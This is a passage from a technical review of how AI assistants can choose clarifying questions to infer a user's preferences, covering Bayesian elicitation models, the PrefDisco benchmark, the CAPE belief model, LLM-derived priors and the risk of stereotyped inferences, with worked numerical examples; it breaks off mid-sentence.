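# Choosing clarifying questions to infer a user's preferences

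## Learning what a new user wants from a few questions

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking. The problem is older than chatbots, but it matters a good deal for AI assistants, which write a new answer to every request and could write it in many ways. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants clinical precision, with anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols. The other is a patient without medical training who wants plain language and steps to follow. The therapist's answer would not suit the patient, and neither person is likely to say beforehand which kind of answer they want.

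So the assistant has to ask, either for missing facts or about how the user wants the task handled. How long the pain has lasted and whether it runs down the leg are facts that might change which treatment is right. How much anatomy the user cares to read affects only the explanation. The subject here is the second kind of question, and missing facts are discussed only for contrast. The two kinds overlap a little in practice. "Are you a clinician?" asks for a fact, but an assistant would mostly use the reply to guess how the person likes to read.

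A criterion is a dimension on which users may differ, such as level of detail or use of analogies. Each criterion has a set of possible values, often a scale from 1 to 5, but a user may also be indifferent to it. A user who is indifferent to level of detail would accept a terse or an exhaustive answer, whereas one who wants the middle of the scale would dislike both. A preference profile lists the criteria a user cares about and the value the user wants on each. In a cold start, the assistant knows nothing yet about the user's preferences for the task. Bose and colleagues point out that this can also happen with a returning user, when a new task depends on criteria that earlier conversations never covered. The question budget, written $T$, is the number of questions the assistant may ask before it must respond.

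When an assistant can ask only a few questions, most of them will be about criteria the user doesn't care about. In the data that Bose and colleagues use, a task has 20 to 30 criteria, of which they keep the 15 most relevant. A user cares about two to four of them on average. Suppose a user cares about three of the 15 and the assistant asks about five at random. On average, it will pick one of the three, and about a quarter of the time it will pick none. It therefore helps to learn from earlier users how preferences go together, as Bose and colleagues' method, CAPE, does with a belief model. The assistant can then use an answer about one criterion to infer preferences about others it never raised.

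### The problem as a decision process

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next based on what has happened so far, so a question policy picks the next question from the conversation so far. A reward is a number that scores how well things went. A prior is what one believes before hearing an answer, and a posterior is what one should believe afterward. The standard way to combine these is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that acts step by step without being able to see something its success depends on.

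Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave elicitation this form. In his model the unseen thing is the user's utility function $u$, which assigns every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. The system has two sorts of action. It can ask a question, which has a cost because questions take time and effort to answer, or it can make a final decision, which ends the process and brings a reward equal to the expected utility of that decision for this user. The utility function itself never changes, so the model assumes that questioning people about their preferences does not alter them. People may answer wrongly, and the model includes the probability that they do. After response $r$ to question $q$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

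$$P(u \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid q, u)\,P(u)}{\int P(r \mid q, u')\,P(u')\,du'}$$

Every candidate utility function gains or loses weight according to how well it would have predicted the answer.

Chajewska et al. (2000) had already taken a probabilistic approach in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. At each step, their method asked the question whose answer was most valuable to the decision, and it stopped once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation fell below a threshold. Boutilier extended this by treating the whole sequence of questions as one problem, since two questions may be valuable together even if each is worthless alone.

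For an assistant that writes answers, Bose and colleagues keep this skeleton and change the parts. The hidden state is the user's preference profile $m^*$. An action $a_t$ picks a criterion that the assistant has not yet asked about, and the observation $v_t$ is the value the user gives for it. The history after $t$ questions is the list of pairs

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \{(a_1, v_1), \ldots, (a_t, v_t)\}$$

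and the policy $\pi(a \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$ gives the probability of asking about each remaining criterion. When the budget runs out, the assistant predicts a complete profile $\hat m$, criteria it never asked about included, and hands it to a language model that writes the response $y$ to task $x$. The aim is the policy with the best expected score over users and tasks:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,m^*}\left[\text{PrefAlign}(y, m^*)\right]$$

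A fixed limit on the number of questions has replaced the penalty for each one, so the assistant never has to judge whether another question is worth the user's trouble. The formulation also no longer accounts for wrong answers. The largest change is to the reward. Boutilier's system chooses from a finite list of decisions with known effects, so it can compute the value of each under any utility function. There is no such list of possible essays on back pain, so someone or something has to read the essay and judge how well it suits the user. PrefAlign is the score for this fit.

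### Invented users and how their answers are scored

PrefAlign comes from the benchmark in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference. The benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. All seven *PrefDisco* authors also co-wrote the CAPE paper, so the method and its test come from one group.

The problems come from ten existing benchmarks, including competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME), medical examination questions (MedQA) and questions about everyday social situations (SocialIQA). Each problem has an answer key, so the correct answer is the same for every user, and only the reasoning and the explanation should vary.

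Li and colleagues then use language models to generate 100 personas, each with an age, occupation, location, hobbies, areas of expertise, learning style, anxieties, backstory and description along the "Big Five" personality traits. They sample 100 problems from each benchmark and assign ten personas to each problem, which makes 1,000 scenarios per benchmark and 10,000 in all. Given a problem and a persona, a language model proposes criteria. Two or three concern skills the problem demands, such as comfort with percentages, and the rest are personal. Another call sets the value the persona wants on each criterion, with an importance from 1 to 5 and a written justification. Finally, each criterion gets a rubric describing what a poor, middling or excellent match would look like for that persona. Each call goes at random to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4, to limit the influence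 of any one model.

One of the personas is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer in Hanoi. Her profile has 23 criteria, and her task is an AIME problem about the share of girls at a school party. She wants a very detailed explanation (5), is not very familiar with algebra (2), and would like gardening analogies (5).

The correlations between preferences in this data therefore come from language models, not real people. Some of them result from the prompt that sets the values, which requires the model to base every preference on the persona's characteristics and keep it consistent with what the same persona preferred on earlier problems. If anxious beginners in the data want both reassurance and small steps, that is because three commercial language models generated that combination. Real anxious beginners may well want both too. But a statistical model fitted to these profiles learns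 the patterns in the language models' output, and the benchmark cannot show whether human users share them.

Something similar holds for sparsity, the claim that each user cares about only a few of the many possible criteria. In Lan's profile, 18 of the 23 criteria have an importance of 4 or 5. The figure of two to four criteria per user appears only after Bose and colleagues filter the data for their own experiments. They drop every criterion that occurs in 10% or more of tasks, to focus on task-specific preferences, and every criterion that fewer than three users hold. Preferences for explanation depth or step-by-step structure, which recur across personas, are likely candidates for removal. The filter makes the elicitation problem harder and in a way purer, but it also creates much of the sparsity, so real users' preferences need not be that sparse.

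The benchmark's simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a given profile and answers the assistant's questions. Li and colleagues wrote two versions. The passive user gives minimal factual answers and reveals a preference only when the assistant asks about it directly. The collaborative user elaborates and volunteers details. Bose and colleagues use the passive version for their main comparison and also instruct it to say it has no strong preference about anything outside the profile. The passive user is a stricter test because the assistant learns only what it asks about.

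The scoring falls to another language model, GPT-4.1, acting as judge. It reads the final response against the rubric for one criterion at a time and gives a score from 1 to 5. The score measures fit, so more of a quality is not always better: for a user who wants simple terminology, a response full of technical terms scores 1 and a plain one scores 5. PrefAlign is the weighted average

$$\text{PrefAlign}(r, P) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

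where $r$ is the response, $P$ the profile, $g_j$ the judge's score on criterion $j$ given the wanted value $v_j$, and $w_j$ the weight of that criterion. In the printed examples the weight is simply the criterion's importance divided by the sum of all the importances.

In Lan's case, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved her problem correctly with ordinary algebra, without asking her any questions. The importance ratings of her criteria add up to 92. The response scored 5 on criteria worth 27 of those points, because the explanation was detailed and orderly. It scored 3 on criteria worth 30 points, and 1 on criteria worth 35, because it had no pictures, analogies or link to her own life. The weighted average is (135 + 90 + 35) / 92, or about 2.8.

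A raw score of 2.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what was attainable. Both papers therefore rescale it between two reference responses: a generic one, written with no information about the user, and an "oracle" one, written with the true profile in hand. The share of oracle is

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{generic}}}$$

so that the generic response scores 0% and the oracle response 100%. A negative value means that the attempt to personalize did harm. The scale has its quirks. For another persona, Tomoko Nakamura, a factory inspector in Osaka, the generic response scored 3.71, the oracle response 3.96, and the response after questioning 3.24. The loss is under half a point on the judge's scale, but it comes to −188% of oracle, since knowing the whole profile had gained only a quarter of a point. Nor does 100% mean a perfect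 response, as the 3.96 shows. Li and colleagues also measure each model against its own generic and oracle responses, whereas Bose and colleagues have one model write the final response for every method, so percentages from the two papers should not be set side by side.

Three graduate students in computer science checked 20 scenarios, two per benchmark, with 20 candidate criteria per scenario. The construction procedure had classed half of the criteria as relevant and half as irrelevant, and the students gave each a yes or no. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.463, which is usually called moderate. Li and colleagues also report that the average annotator matched the majority vote 61.5% of the time. That figure cannot be right as described, because when three people give yes-or-no labels, at least two match the majority on every item, so the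 average cannot fall below two thirds.

The exercise tested whether criteria are relevant to tasks, but not whether the profiles resemble real people, whether simulated users answer as people would, or whether the judge's scores agree with human ones. Bose and colleagues nonetheless cite the benchmark's human evaluation as validating the simulation and the judge as well, which is more than the published annotation task supports. One of the judge's scores gives some reason to want the wider check. Tomoko's most important criteria include a "quiet learning environment", which no written answer can provide, yet the judge gave full marks for it because the answer's tone was calm and methodical.

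### What 21 models did when told to ask

Li and colleagues ran 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model saw only the problem. In the oracle condition, it received the user's full profile at the start. In the discovery condition, a system prompt told it to find out about the user first by asking one or two questions per turn for at most five turns, though it could stop sooner.

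Of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, 61 (29.0%) had normalized scores below zero. Bose and colleagues report this as 29% of elicitation attempts, but each score covers a whole benchmark, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. Six of the 61 scores are within one point of zero, and the table has no error bars. Perhaps more important, no model on any benchmark recovered even half of what knowing the profile would have gained. The best score was 40.3%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, and the worst was −50.4%, by o3 on the logic questions of LogiQA. Five models, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, scored above zero on all ten benchmarks, while o3-mini scored below zero on nine.

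Li and colleagues think asking can make answers worse because the models over-correct based on too little information, changing features that were already fine. Given five turns, most models asked few questions, 1.48 on average. Asking more questions was correlated with better alignment ($r$ = 0.445), and the gain per question was about four times as large for Google's models as for Anthropic's.

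But this correlation could arise because better models also ask more questions, and the paper's own follow-up experiment only partly supports the idea that models do badly because they ask too few. When models had to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, alignment held steady or improved on the social benchmarks, but kept getting worse on MATH and materials science as the number of questions increased. This suggests that asking too few questions is not the only problem.

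Li and colleagues' second explanation is that preferences interfere with reasoning. Accuracy on the underlying problems fell from 65.2% in the baseline to 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after questioning. Two thirds of the drop to 60.1% therefore appears without any questions, when the models only have preferences to satisfy. Li and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on mathematics has made the models rely on a few well-rewarded lines of reasoning, which fail when a user needs a different approach, such as one without calculus. The alignment scores fit this conjecture unevenly. Li and colleagues describe universal degradation in mathematics, yet 16 of the 21 models improved their alignment on AIME, which is harder than MATH.

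A simpler possibility is that the model asks about the wrong thing, as it did in Tomoko's conversation. In the problem, Remy took a test again to see if they could do even better, and the question was how one would describe Remy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had been instructed to learn about the user, asked what kind of test it was and then whether Remy was aiming for a particular grade. Both questions were about the story. The simulated user made up an answer to the first (a math test), and the model learned nothing about Tomoko. One transcript cannot show how common this is, but allowing more questions will not help a model that asks about the wrong thing. This case is also a reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures. The answer in the key is "like a winner", but the model chose "do well" both after questioning and with the full profile, and the paper marks both responses as correct.

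The 21 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how 2026 systems ask questions. *KnowU-Bench* (April 2026) tests a related problem with agents that operate a mobile phone on a user's behalf. It hides the user's profile but gives the agent logs of past behaviour and a simulated user who can answer clarifying questions. Agents that did very well on explicit instructions scored below 50% when the instructions were vague and they had to infer what the user wanted or judge when to step in. The logs give these agents some information about the user before they ask anything, and the score also depends on other skills, such as operating the phone and leaving things alone after a refusal. Still, the drop appears among agents that could do the same sort of task when it was spelled out.

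## Inferring unasked preferences from correlations across users

Suppose a user says they do not want a conversational tone. That answer can also change what the assistant should expect about other criteria. If most earlier users who disliked a conversational tone wanted formal definitions, this user probably wants them too, and the assistant can include them without asking. With five questions and 15 criteria, ten criteria go unasked. For each of them, the assistant can use the mean preference of earlier users, or it can use the belief model to make a better guess from this user's answers.

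### The idea in recommender systems

Collaborative filtering predicts how one person will rate a film or product from other people's ratings. *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis* (2013) traces the first automated versions to GroupLens (1994) and Ringo (1995), recommender systems developed by separate teams. It also describes a 1998 model by Breese and colleagues that groups like-minded users into classes. Within a class, the model treats each rating as independent of the others. A person's rating of one film therefore affects the prediction for another only by changing the model's estimate of which class the person belongs to.

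A system can also choose which ratings to ask for. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, sought the ratings that would most improve a given user's recommendations. Their system holds a probability distribution over the user's rating of every product. When the user rates another product, the system updates these distributions by Bayes' rule, and a different product may then have the highest mean rating. Before asking about a product, the system can run this calculation for each rating the user might give and estimate how much the answer would improve its recommendations. The full calculation was too slow to run while the user waited, so they moved part of it offline. Jin and Si (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering*, criticized earlier active methods for relying on a single fitted model and also accounted for uncertainty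 about the model itself.

Bose and colleagues adapt collaborative filtering to assistants and point out two differences. First, users of a film site all rate items from the same fixed catalogue, whereas an assistant's criteria change with the task, so a correlation learned on one task helps with another only if the same criteria turn up again. Second, a recommender that suggests one film needs to be right about that film and can be wrong about thousands of others, but a written response always has some tone, length and level of formality, whether or not the assistant knows what the user wants. A wrong guess about any criterion the user cares about will show up in the text.

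### A mixture of user types

The general form of CAPE's belief model has an unobserved summary of the user, $z$, which Bose and colleagues call the user embedding. Given $z$ and the task $x$, the criteria are independent of one another:

$$P(m \mid z, x) = \prod_c P(v_c \mid c, z, x)$$

Here $m$ is the preference profile and $v_c$ is the value the user wants on criterion $c$. Two criteria are correlated whenever both depend on $z$, so the model does not need a separate correlation for every pair.

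In the first of CAPE's two versions, $z$ is one of $K$ user types, much like the classes in the 1998 model. After the answers in $\mathcal{H}_t$, the probability of type $k$ is

$$P(z{=}k \mid \mathcal{H}_t, x) \propto P(z{=}k \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(v_i \mid a_i, z{=}k, x)$$

and the prediction for an unasked criterion is an average over the types, weighted by how probable each now is:

$$b_t(v \mid c) = \sum_k P(v \mid c, z{=}k, x)\, P(z{=}k \mid \mathcal{H}_t, x)$$

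An invented example with two types shows the arithmetic.

| | Type A (casual) | Type B (formal) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wants a conversational tone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Wants formal definitions | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Before any question, the chance that a user wants formal definitions is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The assistant asks about conversational tone and the user says no. A type A user would say no with probability 0.1 and a type B user with probability 0.8, so

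$$P(B \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.889$$

The chance that the user wants formal definitions is now 0.111 × 0.3 + 0.889 × 0.8 = 0.744, although the assistant never asked about them. A yes answer would have lowered it to 0.391. Weighted by how likely each answer was, the two predictions average to the original 0.55, because the assistant can't expect an answer to raise or lower its estimate on average.

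The answer about tone changes the prediction about definitions only because the types differ on both criteria. If A and B had wanted formal definitions equally often, the answer would have been just as informative about the user's type, but the prediction about definitions would have stayed the same.

### The regression behind the results

CAPE's other belief model predicts each criterion with its own linear regression:

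$$v_c = \beta_c^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers that encodes the answers so far, $\beta_c$ holds the weights for criterion $c$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The model covers 15 criteria per task, so each regression draws on the other 14. Each of those contributes an indicator, which is 1 if the assistant has an answer and 0 if it does not, and the answer itself on a normalized scale, or 0 if there is none. These 28 inputs and an intercept give each criterion 29 weights. Bose and colleagues count about 400 distinct criteria across their four domains, so the model has about 400 × 29 = 11,600 weights, which they round to 12,000.

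The indicator is necessary because a 0 for the answer could otherwise mean either a firm rejection or no answer. Suppose normalized answers run from 0 to 1, and the regression for formal definitions has an intercept of 3.2, a weight of 0.8 on the indicator for tone and a weight of −1.6 on the answer about tone (again invented numbers). With no answers, it predicts 3.2 on the five-point scale. If the user strongly rejects a conversational tone, the indicator is 1 and the answer is 0, so the prediction rises to 4.0. If the user strongly wants a conversational tone, both are 1, so the prediction falls to 2.4.

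Bose and colleagues describe CAPE as keeping a posterior over the user embedding and updating it after every answer. That is true of the mixture. In the regression, $z$ is a fixed encoding of what the user said, which leaves nothing about $z$ to be uncertain of. The uncertainty lies in the weights, which have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ learned from earlier users. The prediction is

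$$b_t(v \mid c) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_c^\top z,\; z^\top \Sigma_c z + \sigma^2\right)$$

Data from more earlier users would shrink $\Sigma_c$. More answers from the current user only change $z$, which can make the first part of the variance smaller or larger, and the noise $\sigma^2$ stays the same. So the regression's predictions don't reliably become more certain as the user answers more questions, whereas in the mixture model a run of consistent answers pushes the probability of one type toward 1.

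All the main results use the regression, which beat the mixture on every dataset, according to Bose and colleagues. The scores are therefore evidence that linear correlations are useful, since alignment stays near the population average without correlations, but they are not evidence that tracking a posterior over users helps.

Each correlation is based on little data. A task has 50 users, each of whom cares about two to four of its 15 criteria. If every user cared about three, an average of only one or two users would care about both criteria in any given pair (50 × 3 / 105 ≈ 1.4). Criteria that recur across tasks add examples, and the prior on the weights limits the effect of chance patterns. The test tasks are absent from the training data, so correlations learned from other tasks must also hold in the test tasks. The published description does not explain how a regression that uses one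 set of 14 other criteria applies to a task where the same criterion appears with a different set.

### When there are no earlier users

A new product has no earlier users to learn from. Bose and colleagues suggest collecting complete profiles through user studies or annotation, which means asking each early participant about all the criteria. Getting the starting beliefs from a language model, as *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) does, would take less work. *Agentic-Priors* lists the first version of CAPE among the methods that need data from comparable earlier users.

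Their method learns from choices between options instead of answers to questions. Each option $j$ has a list of attributes $x_j$, such as travel time and cost, and the user has a weight on each attribute, $\beta$. The probability that the user picks option $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(x_j^\top \beta)}{\sum_l \exp(x_l^\top \beta)}$$

A language model has no good way to state these weights, because utility has no natural unit. So the prompt asks how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, for example, and a formula converts the reply into a weight. The converted replies become the mean of a prior,

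$$\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{\text{LLM}}, \sigma^2 I)$$

which Bayes' rule then updates as the user makes choices. The identity matrix $I$ gives every weight the same spread and makes all of them uncorrelated.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of human choices, six from surveys with hypothetical options and one from real trips in London. They held out 100 people per dataset. Before any of their choices were observed, the prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than one centred on zero. The two largest gains are inflated because the zero-centred prior did worse than chance on those two transport datasets.

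A more useful comparison is with a hierarchical Bayes model, which uses survey data to estimate a population's average preferences and how preferences vary within it. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted this model to surveys of increasing size and recorded the size at which it outperformed the language model's prior. They measured performance mainly by log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the option the person chose, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

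| Dataset | Accuracy from task description alone (%) | Accuracy with facts about the user (%) | Worth of the prior with user facts, in surveyed users (log-loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro (train, maglev or car) | 55.8 | 62.5 | 10 |
| LPMC (London trips) | 46.8 | 61.9 | 18 |
| Cars (US) | 56.5 | 52.3 | 7 |
| Cars (China) | 44.6 | 43.6 | 6 |
| Electric vehicles | 55.9 | 53.5 | 18 |
| Beer | 40.6 | 48.2 | 38 |
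| Credit cards | 65.9 | 62.7 | 12 |

So by log-loss, the prior is about as useful as data from roughly 6 to 40 surveyed users. By accuracy, it matches about six users at most on every dataset except beer. The low end of the log-loss range is also fairly weak evidence for the prior. On the Chinese car data, the prior had a worse log-loss than the zero-centred one, and it beat the smallest surveys only because models fitted to a handful of people are badly overconfident.

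Most of the prior's value comes from the language model's knowledge of the task. Measured by log-loss, a prior without any facts about the user was worth about as many surveyed people as one with them on five of the seven datasets. On the other two, leaving out the facts reduced the prior's worth from 10 people to 6 (Swissmetro) and from 38 to 22 (beer).

The language model's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. On Swissmetro, Arcanjo and colleagues also asked it for a plausible range around each quantity and used that range to set the spread of the prior. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the prior adapted to choices as fast as the one with a fixed spread. With the original ranges, log-loss after six choices was 0.842, against 0.624 for the fixed spread. Asking eight times and setting the spread from the variation between replies gave 0.765, which was still worse than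 the fixed spread. They ran this check on only one dataset, but it suggests that a language model's confidence about a user should not be trusted without testing.

The language model's prior has no correlations between preferences, which is an important limitation for inferring unasked ones. Arcanjo and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the prior's covariance with the population's while keeping its mean. Before any choices were observed, accuracy changed by at most two points. As choices were added, accuracy improved faster with the population's covariance on every dataset except Swissmetro. On the credit-card data, accuracy after 11 choices was 77.5% with the population's covariance, compared with 70.9% for the original prior and 77.9% for the full population model. Covariance also includes how much each preference varies, so the gain may not come entirely from correlations. Still,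 the test used real people's choices, so it is better evidence than CAPE's synthetic profiles that population structure speeds up learning about an individual.

Updating with an explicit model also seems better. When Arcanjo and colleagues put the user's past choices into the prompt and had the language model predict the next one, its predictions were never significantly more accurate than the Bayesian method's and were up to 18 points less accurate.

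Simulated people are another substitute for earlier users. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to decide when to offer unprompted help and how to phrase it. They sampled 1,000 adult personas from a dataset based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, an assistant proposed something, and the simulated person judged the proposal, explained why and described a preferred response. This produced about 100,000 training examples, each labeled with the preferences involved: timing, priorities between tasks, the assistant's autonomy, communication style and adaptation to the setting. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on these examples, then adapted it to individual users using those users' feedback.

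In simulation, the fine-tuned model's choice to speak or stay silent matched the user's judgment 81.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the untuned model and 39.3% for one trained on responses without the preference labels. Rated quality rose less, from 0.797 for the untuned model to 0.915 for the fine-tuned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14.0% is oddly low for a choice between two options, since always doing the opposite of the untuned model would have scored 86.0%, unless some of its errors were unusable output. Much of the improvement in timing could therefore come from learning how often to speak, which requires no knowledge of how preferences correlate. Adapting the model to individuals with the method Xuan and colleagues propose did not significantly improve it further on activities outside the training data.

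Performance improved most between 10 and 100 personas, but timing and quality were slightly lower with 1,000. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the additional personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data.

The scores also depended on which language model played the user. Agreement on timing was 0.875 with GPT-4.1, which had also generated the training data, but 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama-3.1-70B. Llama nonetheless gave the highest quality ratings of the three. If correlations between preferences vary as much between simulators, a belief model fitted to one simulator's users could make poor predictions for another's, and even worse ones for real people.

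Xuan and colleagues also had 34 people each compare ten pairs of responses. Overall, participants preferred the personalized response 62% of the time. But the assistant had personalized those responses to synthetic personas, whose preference histories the participants did not know. The result suggests that the personalized responses seemed more appropriate in general, but it cannot show that the assistant had inferred what a particular participant wanted.

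Neither study tests whether a language model can supply realistic correlations. Surveying real users would be more direct, and even a small survey estimates average preferences more accurately than the language model does. Estimating correlations would probably require surveying more people, since correlations take more data to estimate than averages.

### Users whose preferences combine unusually

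Correlations mislead when a user does not fit the pattern. In the two-type example, 25.6% of users who say no to a conversational tone also do not want formal definitions. For these users, the answer makes the prediction worse, because it raises the estimated probability that they want formal definitions from 0.55 to 0.744.

Squared error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the user wants formal definitions, 0 if not). Among users who say no to tone, using the belief model instead of the population average lowers this error from 0.20 to 0.07 for those who want formal definitions but raises it from 0.30 to 0.55 for those who don't. Across both groups the error falls from 0.23 to 0.19, even though the belief model does worse for a quarter of these users.

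Asking directly corrects only part of the error. If the user now says they do not want formal definitions, the assistant has the right answer for that criterion, but the probability of type B falls only from 0.889 to 0.696. The assistant will still treat the user as probably formal when it infers their other preferences.

A different problem arises when a user wants both a conversational tone and formal definitions. After both answers, the probability of type A is 0.628, not far from its starting value of 0.5, so the predictions for other criteria are most of the way back to the population average. Although both questions were informative, the assistant has learned little beyond the answers themselves.

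Adding a type for such users would help if enough earlier users had the same combination. Another option is the model that Boutilier and colleagues used in their experiments, which comes from Ross and Zemel's *Multiple Cause Vector Quantization*. It divides the things to be predicted into groups, each with a few possible states, and lets the groups vary independently. With tone in one group and rigour in another, the model could represent a person who is casual about tone and strict about rigour. But an answer about tone would then carry no information about formal definitions, so the assistant would have to ask about them even with typical users, whose preference it could otherwise have inferred.

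The regression does not force users into types. It adds up the contributions of their answers, so it cannot learn that two answers mean something different together than they do separately. The variance of its predictions tends to be larger for combinations of answers that were rare among earlier users, so a high variance could be a reason to ask another question or stay closer to a neutral default. CAPE's final step does not use this information, because the model that writes the response receives the predicted values without their variances.

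Bose and colleagues report average alignment but give no separate figures for users with unusual combinations of preferences. Their data may contain few such users, because the instruction was to keep each profile consistent with its persona.

### Correlations that track social groups

CAPE's belief model receives only the user's answers, not their age, gender or nationality. The correlations it learns can still reflect social groups, because two preferences of a *PrefDisco* persona may both stem from the same trait, such as age or occupation. If many personas resemble Le Thi Lan, the floral designer who likes gardening analogies and is not very familiar with algebra, the belief model will learn to predict weak algebra for anyone who wants such analogies. A botanist with a mathematics degree who wants them would then get a simpler explanation than they wanted.

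Part of the objection to such stereotyping is that the errors fall unevenly. Suppose 90% of earlier users belong to one group and 10% to another. Among users who reject a conversational tone, 74% of the larger group want formal definitions, but only 30% of the smaller group do. If both groups reject the tone equally often, a model fitted to everyone will predict about 70%. That is nearly right for the larger group and far too high for the smaller one, but the smaller group's errors would hardly affect an average score.

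But someone could object to such a prediction even if it were accurate for their group. A patient may resent getting a simplified account of their treatment just because people who gave similar answers usually prefer one. Or they may not notice that details were left out.

On the other hand, an assistant that infers nothing falls back on the population average, which reflects the majority's taste even more directly. A belief model at least lets the user's own answers change the prediction. The objection therefore seems strongest where the evidence for a guess is thin and a mistake would have serious consequences, as with medical detail, so those are good cases in which to ask the user.

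The results of Arcanjo and colleagues give some empirical support to the worry about stereotypes. Giving the language model facts about the user raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. Two of the three datasets with gains recorded habits and circumstances in some detail, such as whether a Londoner had a driving licence or how often a shopper bought beer. For the credit-card customers, the language model had only age, gender and income, and accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.7%, the only statistically significant drop of the four. The hierarchical model fitted to real customers gained almost nothing from the same facts (74.1% to 74.5%). So there was probably little to learn from these customers' demographics, and the language model drew conclusions from them anyway. This is one dataset with 100 test users, and the language model used demographics directly, which CAPE does not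 do.

Bose and colleagues acknowledge that population data can amplify bias. They propose that systems disclose when a response is based on inference instead of explicit statements, and let users correct the inferences. They did not test either measure, and the prompt in their experiments makes disclosure harder because it describes the predicted profile to the response-writing model as information "gathered from a conversation with the user", although with CAPE much of the profile is inferred. To disclose its inferences, a system would first have to keep them separate from the user's answers.

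Correcting inferences also takes effort from the user. After five questions, ten criteria are still inferred, so a user who checked them all would have to consider 15 things instead of five. An assistant could mention only the inferences that changed the response most, for instance by saying that it left out the anatomy and can add it. The belief model could then treat a correction as another answer and revise its other predictions, although the two-type example shows that the revision may be too small.

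There is a little evidence that people like being able to correct an assistant. In another part of their human study, Xuan and colleagues divided the 34 participants between a version of the assistant that never changed, one that adjusted after each round of feedback and one that alternated between the two. After ten interactions, people with the adjusting version gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and overall satisfaction. Several people with the unchanging version said their ratings seemed to have no effect. Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because each version had only about 11 people. They also did not vary whether the assistant told people what it had inferred, so the study cannot show whether people would notice a wrong inference and bother to correct it.

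## Deciding which question to ask next

With a belief model, an assistant can predict many preferences from a few answers, but it still has to choose which answers to get. To compare questions it needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is entropy. If a preference $v$ takes each of its possible values with probability $p(v)$, its entropy in bits is

$$\mathrm{H}[v] = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

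A preference has an entropy of 0 bits if the assistant already knows it. A yes-or-no preference has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if one answer has probability 0.9.

### Uncertainty, information and value

Under uncertainty sampling, the assistant asks about the criterion with the highest entropy. This is easy to compute, but it ignores what an answer would reveal about the other criteria.

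Information gain takes the connections into account. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, defined it as the expected fall in entropy that an observation brings. In CAPE's mixture model, the uncertain quantity is the user's type $z$, and the gain from asking about criterion $c$ is

$$I(v_c; z) = \mathrm{H}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathrm{H}[z \mid v_c = v] = \mathrm{H}[v_c] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathrm{H}[v_c \mid z]$$

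The two expressions are always equal, and the second is usually easier to compute. It is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the assistant knew the user's type.

We can extend the two-type example with a third criterion, step-by-step layout, which half the users of each type want. Overall, 55% of users want a conversational tone, so the answer to a question about tone has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Within the types, the entropy is 0.469 bits (A) and 0.722 bits (B), or 0.595 on average, so asking about tone gains 0.397 bits of information about the user's type. Formal definitions have the same overall entropy, but the types differ less on them, so the gain is 0.191 bits. Layout has the highest overall entropy, 1 bit, but its entropy within each type is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling would therefore ask about layout first, while choosing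 by information gain would put it last.

The zero is a little misleading, because the assistant would still learn which layout the user wants. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that information gain equals the entropy of the answer when the hidden quantity fully determines that answer. This holds here if users answer truthfully and the hidden quantity is the whole preference profile instead of the type. Uncertainty sampling is then the same as maximizing information about the profile. The two rules disagree only because information about the type leaves out what the assistant learns about the criterion itself.

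Both kinds of learning matter for the final response. Suppose the assistant's error is the sum of the squared errors on the three criteria. Asking about either tone or definitions lowers the expected error by 0.278, while asking about layout lowers it by 0.250. The advantage of asking about tone would be larger if there were ten more criteria that depended on the type.

Expected value of information measures the effect on the response directly. If $U(y, m)$ is how well response $y$ suits a user with profile $m$, the value of asking about $c$ is

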